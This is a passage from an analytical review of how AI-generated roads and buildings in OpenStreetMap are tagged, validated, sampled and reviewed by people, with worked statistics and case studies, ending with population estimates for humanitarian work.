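Buildings without tags are also hard to identify as machine-drawn. Memduhoğlu (2026), in *Machine Learning Classification of AI-Generated and Human-Mapped Buildings in OpenStreetMap*, analysed the shapes of more than 9 million buildings in 15 cities. Tockner (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of AI Adoption on the Sustainability of OpenStreetMap*, cites this work as showing that AI and human outlines overlap so much that they are difficult to tell apart reliably.

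A detector could still be useful for choosing which roads to check. It works best on machine output that people have barely edited, and those roads most need checking. It can't replace a tag when someone later wants to find every road from a particular model, including those that mappers have partly corrected.

### When a feature loses its source

Facebook's roads in Thailand had the tag "import=yes", so mappers could identify them as a group. Without the tag, they would have had to find the roads one at a time. One mapper suggested drawing the tagged roads in a different style on his own maps and keeping them out of routing. Peter proposed marking them all as unpaved, since correcting the few paved ones would take less work than marking them all as paved and correcting the rest.

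Some machine-generated map data is never tagged as such. Smaller laboratories can now generate their own road and building data, and HeiGIT's *New Paper "Transparency and Trust in Collaborative Mapping"* warns that this data may enter OpenStreetMap in small or medium-sized batches without its source being declared.

Other maps then copy the features. Suppose a mapper adds a building to OpenStreetMap that Microsoft's model detected by mistake, squares its corners and removes the source tag. Overture copies OpenStreetMap's buildings and can record only that this one came from OpenStreetMap. An aid worker who finds the building in OpenStreetMap, Overture and Microsoft's own data has no tag to show that all three copies come from one model.

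Features without a source also enter training data, since developers train models such as Facebook's road detector and fAIr on OpenStreetMap. If the map's building outlines include boulders that an earlier model mistook for houses, the new model learns to make the same mistake. Tests against the same map will hide the problem. Suppose the new model outlines 80 real buildings and 20 boulders, and the reference data already contains 15 of those boulders as buildings. The measured precision would be 95%, when the true figure is 80%. Omissions in the map also carry over to the new model.

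Rapid's way of comparing its roads with the map could also preserve errors. The software offers only roads that OpenStreetMap lacks, so a better model won't remove a false road that somebody accepted years ago. If a local mapper visits the place and deletes the road, the software may offer it again to the next volunteer unless it keeps track of deletions.

In a November 2025 talk at State of the Map Europe, *Transparency and Trust in Collaborative Mapping*, Andorful reported that contributors have asked for a standard tag on each feature or a label on each changeset, along with stronger oversight by the OpenStreetMap Foundation. A tag on the feature is copied with the data to other maps, but any mapper can remove it. A changeset label stays in OpenStreetMap's permanent history, but someone who downloads only the current map won't see it. Using both would be safer, as would recording separately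 whether a person checked the feature, because a source tag alone doesn't show whether someone examined a building or just clicked to accept it.

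## Automatic checks and sample inspections

A source tag can show that a model drew a road, but not that the road exists. Mapping teams can't visit every road, so they run automatic checks on the whole map and inspect a sample by hand.

### Rules for impossible content

A rule-based validator is a program that tests features against fixed rules. JOSM's *Help/Preferences/Validator* documents the rules in the JOSM editor, which shows the mapper a warning when, for example:

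- a road crosses a river, a railway or another road on the same level without a shared point
- two roads run along the same stretch of line
- a road ends within 10 metres of another road without joining it
- a single straight segment is longer than 15 kilometres

Facebook's reviewers added rules to catch typical faults of machine-drawn roads. According to the OpenStreetMap Wiki, they searched for minor roads 10 to 60 metres long, roads across water without a bridge, roads through buildings, and roads that did not line up between neighbouring squares. Very short roads are suspicious because thinning a road mask to lines tends to leave stubs. Facebook also added a check to Rapid for clusters of new roads with no link to the existing network.

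Overlap rules are useful for buildings too. In *My validation of the day*, a message to HOT's mailing list, a mapper described using JOSM to find houses that appear twice. These duplicates inflate building counts and tend to occur where two task squares meet and two volunteers have each drawn the same house.

A rule can compare a feature only with what is already on the map. Early Rapid users saw houses under suggested roads, but some of those houses were not on the map, so the rule about roads through buildings could not detect the overlap. Places with few mapped buildings are often the ones that most need machine-drawn roads.

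A false road can also pass every rule on a complete map. Suppose a model labels a dry riverbed as a road and draws it as a smooth line 3 km long, properly joined to the highway. The line crosses no building, duplicates no other road and is too long to look like a stub.

*Geo-Data-Driven HD Map Generation Workflow with Integrated Reference-Free Constraint-Based Verification* (2026) tested this kind of rule on lane-level maps of German cities. The rules found all 30 defects that the researchers had planted: ten missing heights, ten lanes that were too narrow and ten lanes that led back into themselves. This is unsurprising, because the researchers planted only defects that they had written rules to find. The rules found no violations in 58 maps generated from official road data, but the paper does not treat this as proof that the maps are correct.

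Liu and colleagues compared OpenStreetMap's lane tags with satellite and street-level images at 44 approaches to junctions and found that the tags gave the correct layout at only 13. Software can flag a missing tag, but a tag that gives a three-lane road two lanes is still valid, so finding the mistake requires checking the tag against an image.

### Warnings that lead to new errors

Validators can lead mappers to add false features to a map. *Some Thoughts on Phantom Fords* (Johnson, 2025) describes how this happens in the deserts of the US Southwest. Many validators show an error where a road crosses a waterway with no bridge, culvert (a pipe under the road) or ford marked. The quickest way to clear the error is to mark a ford, and many mappers do this, sometimes without looking closely at the image.

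Often there is no water to ford at the flagged crossing. The "waterway" may be a dry gully, or the road and stream may never meet because both lines come from old, badly placed government data. The validator flagged a real inconsistency, but the mapper replaced it with a nonexistent ford that passes the check. A drop in warnings is therefore weak evidence that a map is improving.

The 10-metre rule carries a more serious risk. OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Unconnected ways* points out that some roads, such as dead ends, stop short of the next one and should stay unconnected on the map. If a mapper joins two streets that end on either side of a garden wall, the warning disappears and route planners send cars through the wall. The correct fix is to add the dead-end tag, which also clears the warning. JOSM tells users not to fix anything unless they are sure it is wrong.

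### Detectors that learn from errors

Fixed rules also raise many false alarms at complicated places such as motorway interchanges, and someone has to choose every distance and angle threshold. In *Automated Quality Assessment of Geospatial Vector Data*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to recognise errors instead. They made examples by damaging correct maps of Los Angeles, Munich and Singapore, moving buildings until they overlapped and making roads stop short of a junction or run past it.

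The best version found overlapping buildings with an F1 of 0.96 to 0.99, but this is of limited use because ordinary geometry software can calculate exactly whether two outlines overlap. The highest F1 on roads was about 0.64, for roads in Los Angeles that ran past a junction. The published precision, recall and accuracy imply that about half the roads in that test had an error, so flagging every road would have scored an F1 of about 0.67, slightly better than the model.

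A detector for badly drawn buildings did much better. *GeoAI-based post-segmentation quality validation of building footprints via spatial feature engineering* used drone photographs of five sites near Dhaka in Bangladesh. The researchers described each machine-drawn outline with measurements of its shape and surroundings, including its compactness:

compactness = 4π × area / perimeter²

The compactness of a shape, calculated as 4π times its area divided by the square of its perimeter, is 0.79 for any square. A strip 2 metres wide and 50 metres long scores 0.12 and is more likely to be a wall or a piece of road than a house.

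The best detector was a decision tree, which sorts outlines by a series of yes-or-no questions about the measurements. At a site the researchers had kept out of training, it flagged 1,044 of 4,162 outlines, of which 993 were faulty, and missed another 144 faulty ones. Removing the flagged outlines would cut the share of faulty ones from 27.3% to 4.6%, but would also remove 51 good outlines. Another model would have left only 3.8% faulty, but it flagged 631 good outlines, about a fifth of all the good ones. The first model suits a team that deletes whatever the software flags, while a team with time to review the flagged outlines might choose the second.

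The paper counts merged, split and ragged outlines as faulty along with false buildings, so these figures don't show how well the detector finds false buildings specifically. People also judged the outlines on the same photographs as the building models, so the test recorded a haystack as a good building if it looked like a roof to both the model and the person.

### Evidence from outside the map

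A second image is the most widely available outside evidence, but it rarely lines up exactly with the first. Li, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *DragOSM*, assembled 179,265 OpenStreetMap buildings from 41 cities with hand-corrected positions, because existing outlines often sit beside the buildings in a newer image. A program that only looked for a roof inside each outline would flag many real houses as errors. It has to shift the outlines into place first, but a shift large enough to correct a real house's outline may also move a false outline onto a neighbouring roof.

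GPS traces can confirm that a road exists, since repeated vehicle tracks along a line are hard to explain otherwise. A lack of traces is much weaker evidence that there is no road. An engineer on Facebook's road project said in 2019 that the team was mostly mapping places with no GPS traces in OpenStreetMap. A check that rejected every road without a trace would reject nearly all the roads in such places.

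Checking a map against an official list of place names would have caught the fake towns in Idaho. This check works less well for small settlements, because a name may be missing only because the list is incomplete. Software should send the missing names to someone who knows the area instead of deleting them.

A second model is cheap to run everywhere, but its agreement may mean little. The chance that both models are wrong about the same object is

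P(both wrong) = P(A wrong) × P(B wrong, given that A is wrong)

Comparing two models' maps removes fewer errors when the models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose models A and B each mistake 100 of the same 1,000 boulders for houses. If their errors are unrelated, B will repeat about 10 of A's errors, so keeping only the houses that both models find removes about 90 of A's 100 false houses. If the models learned from the same labels and images, B might repeat 80 of them. The comparison would then remove only 20, and the other 80 would look more credible because both models had found them.

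### When the reference data shares its errors

Every check in this section that compares two sources depends on those sources not sharing errors. The World Bank's building benchmark did not meet this condition where it tested Overture against HOT's mapping, because both contain buildings from OpenStreetMap.

The scores show signs of this overlap. Balogun and colleagues report that Overture's matched outlines had a near-perfect median IoU of 0.965 but a mean of only 0.782. This gap suggests a mixture of nearly identical outlines, probably copies, and others that agree much less well. The Global Building Atlas had a median of 0.625 and a mean of 0.686. Overture also had a higher F1 against HOT's data than against SpaceNet 7, whose outlines did not come from OpenStreetMap, even though the SpaceNet test accepted looser matches. The places differed too, so the comparison can't show how much of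 Overture's lead comes from copying.

A safer test uses new reference data. People who have not seen the map draw the buildings in randomly chosen areas, working from an image that the model has not used. This takes longer than downloading existing data, but it gives better evidence, even with a few hundred independently drawn buildings instead of a million copied ones.

### Gaps and dates in the reference data

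Even independent reference data can understate a map's accuracy if it is incomplete. *Evaluating AI-Driven Automated Map Digitization in QGIS* (2025) tested a building detector against OpenStreetMap. In one run, the detector found every building in the reference data and 96 others, which counted as false positives and reduced its precision to 76.9%. If half of the 96 were real buildings missing from OpenStreetMap, the true precision would be about 88%.

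Differences in date have the same effect, as with the new settlements in the World Bank benchmark. A house demolished since the reference survey counts as an omission even if the new map is correct to leave it out. For this reason, *Toward Seasonal Guidelines for Robust Deep-Learning Sentinel-2 Building Detection* (2026) removed every part of its test area where buildings had changed between 2019 and 2025. It also added structures missing from the official building data, such as greenhouses.

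Removing changed areas makes the test fairer, but it also removes new suburbs and building sites. A score from unchanged streets may not apply to a fast-growing town, so an agency that needs a map of one should find reference images from the right month instead.

### Comparing maps with new images

Software can also compare a finished map directly with a recent image and report where they differ. *UniMap-Verify* (Yang, Mou and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to do this for buildings. The researchers had plenty of matching maps and images but assumed that examples of real errors would be scarce, so they made false pairs by combining the map of one place with the image of another. Most of these pairs were random early in training, but later most came from similar places, such as two dense neighbourhoods with a regular street grid, so the model had to compare the positions of the buildings.

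The table gives the results in percent. AUROC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen bad tile a higher error score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would score 50%. The third column covers only tiles where the disagreement takes up at most 1% of the image.

| Test images | AUROC, all errors | AUROC, small errors | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inria (five regions, including Austin and Vienna) | 64.8 | 56.9 | 60.3 | 66.4 |
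| WHU (Christchurch) | 80.8 | 59.2 | 81.4 | 73.2 |
| OpenMapCD (40 regions) | 80.2 | 67.6 | 81.0 | 76.0 |

An Inria tile is about 77 metres wide, so 1% of it is 59 square metres, the size of a small house. The model is therefore only slightly better than guessing when a single house is wrong. Trained only on Europe and North America, it still performed well in new regions, with an AUROC of 77% in Africa, 79% in Asia and 90% in South America.

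Precision would be much lower on a real map, because about half the test tiles were bad. Suppose 20 of an agency's 1,000 tiles are bad. At the OpenMapCD error rates, the model would flag about 15 of the bad tiles and 174 of the good ones, for a precision of 8%. The model could still save work, since a reviewer would find three-quarters of the bad tiles by looking at 189 tiles instead of 1,000. Yang and colleagues propose using the model this way, to rank tiles for people to inspect.

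Another approach is to map the buildings separately in two images from different dates and mark every pixel where the results differ. *UniBuild* (2026) did this with a model trained only to find buildings. On LEVIR-CD, a standard set of paired images, it detected changes with an F1 of 85.1%. This approach works well for finding new and demolished houses. It is poorly suited to finding old mistakes, because if the model takes a boulder for a house in both images, the software reports no change.

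### What a clean sample shows

None of these checks shows how many errors remain. To estimate that, someone has to inspect features chosen at random. If a share p of the features is wrong, the chance that n random features are all correct is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If an inspector checks 300 random features and finds no errors, the map's true error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. This is because, at an error rate of 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 300 features is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives nearly the same limit. In a map with a million features, an error rate of 1% means 10,000 errors. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes an error-free sample of about 3,000 features, and the map could still contain about 1,000 errors.

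The upper limit on the error rate hardly depends on the size of the map. A sample of 300 with no errors gives about the same limit for a large city as for a continent, although that limit allows far more errors in total across a continent.

If an inspector finds 6 errors in a sample of 300 features, the best estimate of the error rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 0.7% and 4.3%. Correcting those six errors barely improves the map, because a map of a million features would still have roughly 20,000 others.

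These limits hold only if inspectors recognise every error. If they notice half of the false features they look at, finding none in a sample of 300 shows only that the error rate is below about 2%.

To find omissions, which never appear in a sample of mapped features, a team has to inspect randomly chosen areas instead. Suppose 2% of the map's tiles are bad, perhaps because the model missed whole hamlets there. The chance that 50 random tiles include none of them is

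0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

More than a third of such inspections would find nothing wrong. The number of tiles needed for a 95% chance of including at least one bad tile is

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3

which means 149 tiles.

Inspectors may be tempted to save time by checking 50 buildings in each of six tiles. That also makes 300 buildings, but errors tend to cluster, so the buildings in one tile provide partly the same information. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size:

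effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of buildings per tile, and ρ measures how alike buildings in the same tile are, from 0 (no similarity) to 1 (complete similarity). With a ρ of only 0.1, the 300 buildings provide about as much information as 51 independent ones. If inspectors find no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is then roughly 6% instead of 1%.

### Choosing where to look

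A simple random sample mostly contains whatever is common. Suppose a map has 950,000 buildings in towns and 50,000 in rocky highlands, and 10% of the highland buildings are false. A random sample of 300 will include about 15 from the highlands. There is a one-in-five chance that all 15 are real, in which case the inspector would see no sign of the highland errors.

Stratified sampling avoids this by dividing the map into groups, called strata, and drawing a separate sample from each. If the inspector instead checks 150 buildings in the towns and 150 in the highlands, the highland sample will almost certainly reveal the problem. Suppose 1 of the town buildings and 15 of the highland buildings turn out to be false. The error rates are 0.7% and 10%, and the rate for the whole map is their average, weighted by the share of buildings in each group:

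0.95 × 0.7% + 0.05 × 10% ≈ 1.1%

Without the weights, 16 errors in 300 would give an error rate of 5.3%, which is too high because the sample deliberately over-represents highland buildings. Using smaller samples in the towns makes the overall figure slightly less certain, but this is a reasonable trade-off for finding out that the highland data is unreliable.

Inspectors can use earlier tests to decide which groups to sample separately. Balogun and colleagues found that gridded building products generally did worst where there were fewer than 20 buildings per square kilometre and best where there were more than 300. An inspector could therefore take extra samples from sparse areas and from building outlines under 40 square metres, which matched the reference data least often.

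The choice of what to inspect should depend on how much harm an error could cause as well as how likely it is. In a road network, the links that software added to close gaps deserve far more attention than ordinary streets, especially where they cross water. If a district has only 40 such crossings, someone should look at all of them, because a random sample of 20 would have a 50% chance of missing a single false bridge.

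## What human reviewers catch and miss

Volunteers who accept or reject a model's suggestions before upload and inspectors who check a sample afterwards catch only the errors they recognise. Several experiments have compared what people map with and without AI suggestions. Their results differ on whether the suggestions save time, largely because the experiments used different methods of drawing by hand for comparison.

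### HOT's 2021 experiment

In 2021 HOT and the Netherlands Red Cross recruited 24 beginners and 48 experienced mappers. HOT randomly assigned each person to iD, OpenStreetMap's standard web editor, or to RapiD, which adds machine-drawn suggestions. Participants mapped buildings in San Francisco or rural Uganda in one-hour sessions. The call for participants had asked for four groups of more than 50 people, so the test was about a third of its planned size.

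Nesta's *Experiments in collective intelligence design 2.0* reports that beginners created 82% more data with RapiD than with iD, while the quality of their work hardly changed. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, helped to fund the test. If a beginner draws 100 buildings in an hour with iD and 20 are wrong, they would draw 182 with RapiD, of which about 36 would be wrong.

The two published accounts disagree about the experienced mappers. Nesta reports that RapiD slowed them down and lowered the quality of their work. HOT's summary, which bo_hot (2021) posted two months later, reports that they became more efficient after a short slowdown, with no loss of quality. Neither account gives figures for this group. Bo Percival, HOT's director of technology and innovation, told Nesta that experienced mappers first had to unlearn their old methods and would improve with time. He may be right,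 but a one-hour session is too short to show it.

The model also transferred poorly between the two places. Percival said it had learned systematic errors from its free training data, and that a terraced house in San Francisco looks nothing like a hut in rural Uganda. Beginners gained speed in both places, but more on the American images.

### Two tests at Masaryk University

Fila and Štampach, geographers at Masaryk University in Czechia, compared the same two editors in June 2022 at a Dutch mapathon, an event where volunteers map together. For about an hour, 38 people used iD and 45 used RapiD, which offered them building outlines from Microsoft. Two validators then judged each building's shape, rotation, position and size.

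The iD group drew 933 buildings, of which 371 (40%) were correct. The RapiD group produced 6,937, of which 5,906 (85%) were correct. On average, each person produced about 10 correct and 15 wrong buildings with iD, compared with 131 correct and 23 wrong with RapiD.

This is the best result for AI assistance in any of these tests, but 40% is a very low score for drawing by hand. Beginners in the university's later test scored 79%. Fila and Štampach did not separate beginners from experienced mappers, so the two groups may have differed in skill. They call their results indicative. Even in this test, each RapiD user left more wrong buildings on the map than each iD user did.

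The later test, in November 2024, compared HOT's fAIr with drawing by hand in JOSM. *User testing of AI-assisted mapping tool fAIr* (2025) reports that 14 beginners and 12 experienced mappers spent 45 minutes with each tool. Half started with fAIr and half with JOSM, and everyone moved to a new place when they switched tools. The figures in the last two columns of the table are each group's average speed multiplied by its average accuracy, so they are approximate.

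| Group and tool | Buildings per minute | Correct | Correct buildings in 45 minutes | Wrong buildings in 45 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners, JOSM | 2.89 | 79.28% | 103 | 27 |
| Beginners, fAIr | 2.08 | 80.41% | 75 | 18 |
| Experienced, JOSM | 5.69 | 93.45% | 239 | 17 |
| Experienced, fAIr | 1.84 | 75.38% | 62 | 20 |

With fAIr, the experienced mappers produced about a quarter as many correct buildings and slightly more wrong ones. This was at least partly because the model often merged separate buildings into one outline, and fAIr's editor did not let people map complicated buildings properly. Some mappers may have noticed errors that they couldn't fix. A better editor would let them fix those errors, but it would not help mappers who failed to notice an error.

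The beginners' accuracy was nearly the same with both tools, which agrees with HOT's experiment. They scored five points higher than the experienced mappers when both groups used fAIr, but with only 26 people and so many different places, the difference could easily be chance. The test used an early fAIr model, and HOT has since added a newer type, so these scores may not apply to the current tool.

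### Why the speed claims disagree

HOT's partners describe fAIr as much faster than drawing by hand. NetHope, a group that advises nonprofits on technology, says in *fAIr, Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team (HOT)* that HOT nearly doubled the speed of mapping. *Harnessing AI for Humanitarian Impact* (Mandefro, 2026), a review of 11 projects for NetHope, reports 80% faster building identification. Neither source explains what HOT compared fAIr with, and Mandefro notes that the review relies on self-reported results. The 80% figure is close to the gain in HOT's 2021 experiment, but that experiment tested RapiD rather than fAIr.

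Mandefro also says HOT worked with Masaryk University on "scientific validation" of fAIr. In the university's test, people mapped less than half as fast with fAIr as with JOSM.

Much of the disagreement between the two tests comes from the choice of hand-drawing tool. RapiD users mapped about 2.6 buildings per minute in the 2022 test, and beginners using fAIr mapped a fairly similar 2.1 in the 2024 test. By hand, people mapped only 0.4 buildings per minute in iD, while beginners mapped 2.9 in JOSM, which has special tools for drawing buildings. The same AI tool could therefore look five times as fast as iD but slower than JOSM. This comparison is rough because the people and places also differed, but an agency should test an AI tool against the editor its own volunteers use.

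All three tests covered only buildings. *User testing of AI-assisted mapping tool fAIr* points out that JOSM has no comparable tools for roads, so AI assistance might save more time there. An agency should also count the time validators spend on corrections, because a tool that saves a mapper ten minutes but adds fifteen to a validator's work slows the project.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output more than the evidence justifies. A mapper may accept a false building because the model marked it, or overlook a real one because the model did not. Overlooking a building is easy when the editing software presents a series of outlines to accept or reject, since nothing draws the mapper's attention to the ground between them.

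Mappers find it hard to stop trusting the model because its suggestions are usually right. If 95 of 100 suggestions are right, a mapper who accepts them all makes five mistakes, and probably nobody will mention them. Accepting a suggestion also takes less effort than redrawing it. In a comment under HOT's summary, a mapper called G1asshouse complained that AI mapping tools made it hard to report false detections, and described starting to "feel forced to map what the AI has identified".

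HOT's summary argues that advanced mappers are less tempted to accept poor suggestions for the sake of speed. This is plausible, since mainly novices accepted unchecked data after the 2023 earthquake in Turkey and Syria. But the accuracy scores from these experiments can't confirm it, because they count an accepted false building and a real building with a badly drawn corner as the same kind of error. A direct test would mix known false buildings into the suggestions and count how many novices and advanced mappers each accepted.

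Human judgement, which Mandefro recommends as a safeguard against automation bias, offers only partial protection because the bias is itself a flaw in human judgement. Adding a second reviewer who trusts the model as much as the first will not remove the bias.

HeiGIT designed an experiment in Ghana to find out what reviewers do. It recruited 37 student mappers, 24 from the University of Ghana and 13 from the University of Cape Coast, and gave them Meta's machine-drawn roads to edit in JOSM. They could change anything they thought was wrong. Each worked on an area of about 7,885 square kilometres, roughly five times the size of Greater London, in a region they knew. Afterwards they rated the quality of the AI data, their trust in it and their confidence in their own edits.

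HeiGIT gave some of the students the same area without telling them it was shared. If one student deletes a road that another keeps, at least one has probably made a mistake. If both keep it, the road may be real or both may have trusted the model, and finding out which would require evidence from outside the experiment, such as a visit. HeiGIT announced the study on 23 March 2026 without results and said it would next examine whether trust in AI makes mappers less critical.

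### The same image, the same mistake

A careful reviewer who does not trust the model can still repeat its mistakes when both work from the same image. If the model has marked a dry riverbed as a road, the reviewer sees the same pale strip, and looking longer will not help if the image lacks the detail to tell a riverbed from a track.

Training, rest and a slower pace can counter automation bias by making people more critical, but only new evidence can settle a question that the image leaves open. A picture from the rainy season might show water in the riverbed. Elevation data might show that the strip follows the lowest line of a valley, which would make a stream more likely, and a street-level photograph could settle the matter. Facebook's team in Thailand learned how bad one unpaved road was only by visiting it.

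Measured accuracy can be too high for the same reason, as in the building test near Dhaka. The validators in the 2024 Masaryk test presumably judged buildings from images too, since the places were scattered around the world.

### Asking several people

Some projects ask several volunteers to judge each feature and take the majority answer. MapSwipe does this on a phone, with simple questions such as whether an outline matches a building. Each answer takes little time, so a project can collect several for each feature.

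Suppose each reviewer is wrong about 20% of features, and their errors are independent. With three reviewers, the majority is wrong when exactly two are wrong or when all three are:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

The error rate falls from 20% to 10.4%. With nine reviewers it falls to 2%.

The benefit is much smaller if some features fool everyone. Suppose that 10% of features do, perhaps because they are riverbeds that look exactly like roads. To keep each person's overall error rate at 20%, reviewers must be wrong about one in nine of the remaining features:

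0.10 + 0.90 × 1/9 = 0.20

Voting can reduce only the second part.

| Reviewers per feature | Majority error, all errors independent | Majority error, half from features that fool everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 10.1% |

When reviewers make some of the same errors, increasing their number from three to nine triples the work but lowers the error rate by only three percentage points. No number of reviewers can bring the rate below 10%.

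A project can also use split votes to decide which features an expert should check. With three reviewers and independent errors, about 480 of 1,000 features would get a split vote. If an expert settled all of those correctly, only about 8 errors would remain, on features that all three reviewers got wrong. With the shared errors above, the expert would check only about 267 features, but about 101 errors would remain, nearly all on features that every reviewer had confidently approved.

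The number of people who worked on a feature is also a poor guide to how many independent opinions it received. Herrera-Murillo, Ochoa-Ortiz and colleagues studied HOT's Tasking Manager in *Collective Intelligence in Humanitarian Voluntary Geographic Information*. This website divides an area into squares, or tasks, for volunteers to map and validators to check. Validators rejected 8.8% of the tasks that several people had mapped, compared with 3.0% of those that one person had mapped. Part of the difference remained after the researchers allowed for difficulty, urgency and experience. People who mapped the same task did not vote on what it should contain, and often one of them was continuing work that a beginner had left unfinished.

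HOT is now connecting fAIr to MapSwipe. *fAIrSwipe* (Najjar, 2025) describes a plan in which several volunteers check each machine-drawn building, and software then merges the approved ones with OpenStreetMap and uploads them. Places that are hard to judge in the app could go back to the Tasking Manager for someone to map by hand. The volunteers' answers would also help improve the model, but any mistake they all made would enter its training data.

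HOT used a similar process after earthquakes struck Venezuela on 24 June 2026. According to a post by HOT and AWS staff, HOT combined predictions from fAIr and Microsoft's AI for Good Lab, then had MapSwipe volunteers check every one. The volunteers finished Caraballeda, La Guaira and Caracas first. The post does not report how many predictions they rejected, so it does not show what the check achieved.

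HOT delivered fAIr's outputs, including predictions of building damage, to some early responders within 24 hours, apparently before the volunteers had checked them. It did not release the raw predictions as final data. Sharing unchecked predictions can be reasonable in an emergency if the recipients know that they are unchecked and replace them when the checked version arrives.

### Too few validators

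Faster mapping does little good if the results then wait for a validator. Herrera-Murillo and colleagues analysed 312,289 tasks from 746 projects hosted on HOT's Tasking Manager between December 2021 and November 2023. Of the 38,893 participants, 91% were beginners and 6.5% were advanced mappers, who had uploaded at least 500 changesets. The advanced mappers did 98% of the validations, largely because project managers usually bar beginners from validating.

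A typical mapping session lasted about 2 minutes and a typical validation session about 4. A finished task waited a median of 13.2 days for validation, and any false building stayed on the live map during that time. The wait was nearly a month in low-priority projects and usually less than a week in the others.

AI suggestions can lengthen the queue of tasks waiting for validation. Suppose mappers finish 1,000 tasks a week and validators can check the same number. If AI raises the mappers' output by 82% and validators' capacity stays the same, the backlog grows by 820 tasks a week. Nesta reports that faster mapping caused bottlenecks in checking during the 2021 experiment, and HOT warned of the same problem in its summary.

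Training more validators takes time, and poor training could make matters worse. Beginners already need more supervision. Validators rejected 5.9% of the tasks that beginners marked as finished, compared with 3.1% for advanced mappers. These rates probably understate the number of errors, because validators can correct small mistakes themselves and approve the task. Validators were less likely to reject tasks they spent relatively long on, which Herrera-Murillo and colleagues take as a sign of such corrections.

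Urgent projects had the highest rejection rate, at 15.5%, compared with 3.1% for low-priority ones. Urgent tasks tend to be harder, and their validators may be stricter, but the gap remained large after the researchers allowed for difficulty and the mapper's experience. So the maps that responders need soonest are also the ones that most need checking. A rejected task typically waits another day before anyone works on it again, and rejected tasks involve about five times as many mappers on average as tasks that are never rejected.

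One response is to reserve validators for features that require judgement. Software can handle duplicate buildings and missing junctions, and MapSwipe volunteers can remove obvious mistakes. Validators still need to check some of the features that everyone else approved, or they will never find the errors that the others all missed.

### An obvious error that a reviewer approved

Even an obvious error can get past a human reviewer. On 10 August 2018 an OpenStreetMap user renamed New York City with an anti-Semitic slur. OpenStreetMap soon reversed the edit and blocked the user, according to The Map Room's *Anti-Semitic Map Vandalism Strikes Mapbox* (2018). But the edit had already entered the review queue at Mapbox, a company that supplies maps to other apps. Mapbox's system flagged it on 16 August, but a reviewer approved it by mistake. On 30 August the slur appeared on maps in Snapchat,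 Foursquare and the Citi Bike service.

Mapbox's own analysis confirms that software flagged the edit before a person approved it. Gundersen writes in *Zero tolerance for hate speech* that the system "immediately detected" the attack. However, the software marked the edit as significant because it changed a major label, and did not mark the offensive word as an additional risk, since that word appears in many legitimate names. The reviewer may therefore have seen only a notice that an important label had changed. The slur was live for four hours, and Mapbox removed it 57 minutes after a customer reported it.

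Mapbox's reviewers checked about 70,000 changes on an average day and blocked around 50 incidents of vandalism, or one for every 1,400 changes. At five seconds per change, the checks would take 97 hours of work a day. Staying alert through hundreds of harmless edits is hard, and approving the next one is nearly always the right decision.

*Validating every change* (2018), a conference presentation Mapbox gave a month before the failure, reported that the company's reviewers were more than 99% accurate on selected cases. If reviewers miss 1% of 50 incidents a day, one gets through every two days on average. The presentation also described expert mappers who double-checked each review. But Gundersen found that the system had allowed one person to be "a single point of failure", so the second check either did not cover this edit or also failed.

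Gundersen promised redundant reviews. These should work well against errors like the slur, because anyone who read the label properly would have rejected it, and two people are unlikely to have the same lapse of attention. They would be much less effective against a riverbed that looks like a road. An automatic comparison with OpenStreetMap just before release would also have caught the slur, since OpenStreetMap had removed it almost three weeks earlier.

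### What local knowledge and field visits add

People who know a place know things that a satellite image doesn't show. They may know that a track floods every spring, that a large roof covers a market, or that what looks like a row of huts is a brickyard. Remote reviewers often lack this knowledge. Among the minority of Tasking Manager contributors who gave their country, nearly two-thirds came from outside the regions that HOT's four regional hubs serve. Local mappers did a larger share of the work in small, low-priority projects than in urgent ones.

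Herrera-Murillo and colleagues found that validators rejected 4.4% of tasks by mappers from the country being mapped and 2.9% of those by mappers from a different region. This is weak evidence against the value of local knowledge, because the mapper's country was unknown for 42% of tasks and experienced mappers were more likely to state it. Validators who work from images also can't give credit for knowledge that the image does not show. If a tree hides a building from above, they might reject it even though a local mapper has visited it.

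OpenStreetMap gives no special protection to knowledge gained by visiting a place. Percival described how somebody might map a building after visiting it, only for an AI-generated version to overwrite their work. With a tag that records the visit, the next editor would at least know about it, and software could require a person's confirmation before replacing such a feature.

Field visits can answer questions that remote reviewers can't, such as whether a building is a home, whether a gate blocks a road or whether a bridge will carry a truck. In HOT's project in Freetown, Sierra Leone, students and residents took drone photographs, used fAIr to help draw the features and then collected information on the ground. Lamine N'Diaye, who coordinates the project, told AWS that the team had more time for field visits because drawing took less time. If that holds elsewhere, it may be a better argument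 for AI assistance than speed alone, because the hours saved go into checks that a model can't do.

Photographs from one site visit can also help many later reviewers. A project that monitors mangrove planting in Indonesia published photographs with their locations, so donors could compare them with the recorded data without travelling. Photographs of disputed roads and buildings would similarly give remote validators new evidence.

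Field teams can reach only a small part of a large map, and conflict or flooding sometimes keeps them out of the places where the map is most doubtful. They should start with features that reviewers cannot confirm or rule out from images, such as a possible bridge on the only road to a clinic. They should also visit a few places that every remote reviewer approved, and some where the map shows nothing. A team that goes only where reviewers disagreed will miss false buildings that every reviewer accepted and villages that nobody noticed.

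## Population counts and damage maps in humanitarian work

Field teams can't go everywhere, so aid agencies often use maps to estimate how many people live in a district and to decide which settlements to visit. After a disaster, they also use maps that grade the damage to each building. All of these uses start from building outlines, so errors in the outlines carry over into the results.

### From outlines to people

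The simplest population estimate multiplies the number of mapped buildings by an average number of residents:

population = buildings × residents per building

Suppose a district has 10,000 buildings with five residents each, or 50,000 people. In the World Bank benchmark by Balogun and colleagues, Overture's median count ratio was 1.163. At that ratio the map would show 11,630 buildings in the district, and the estimate would be

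11,630 × 5 = 58,150

An agency that ordered one blanket per person would buy 8,150 too many.

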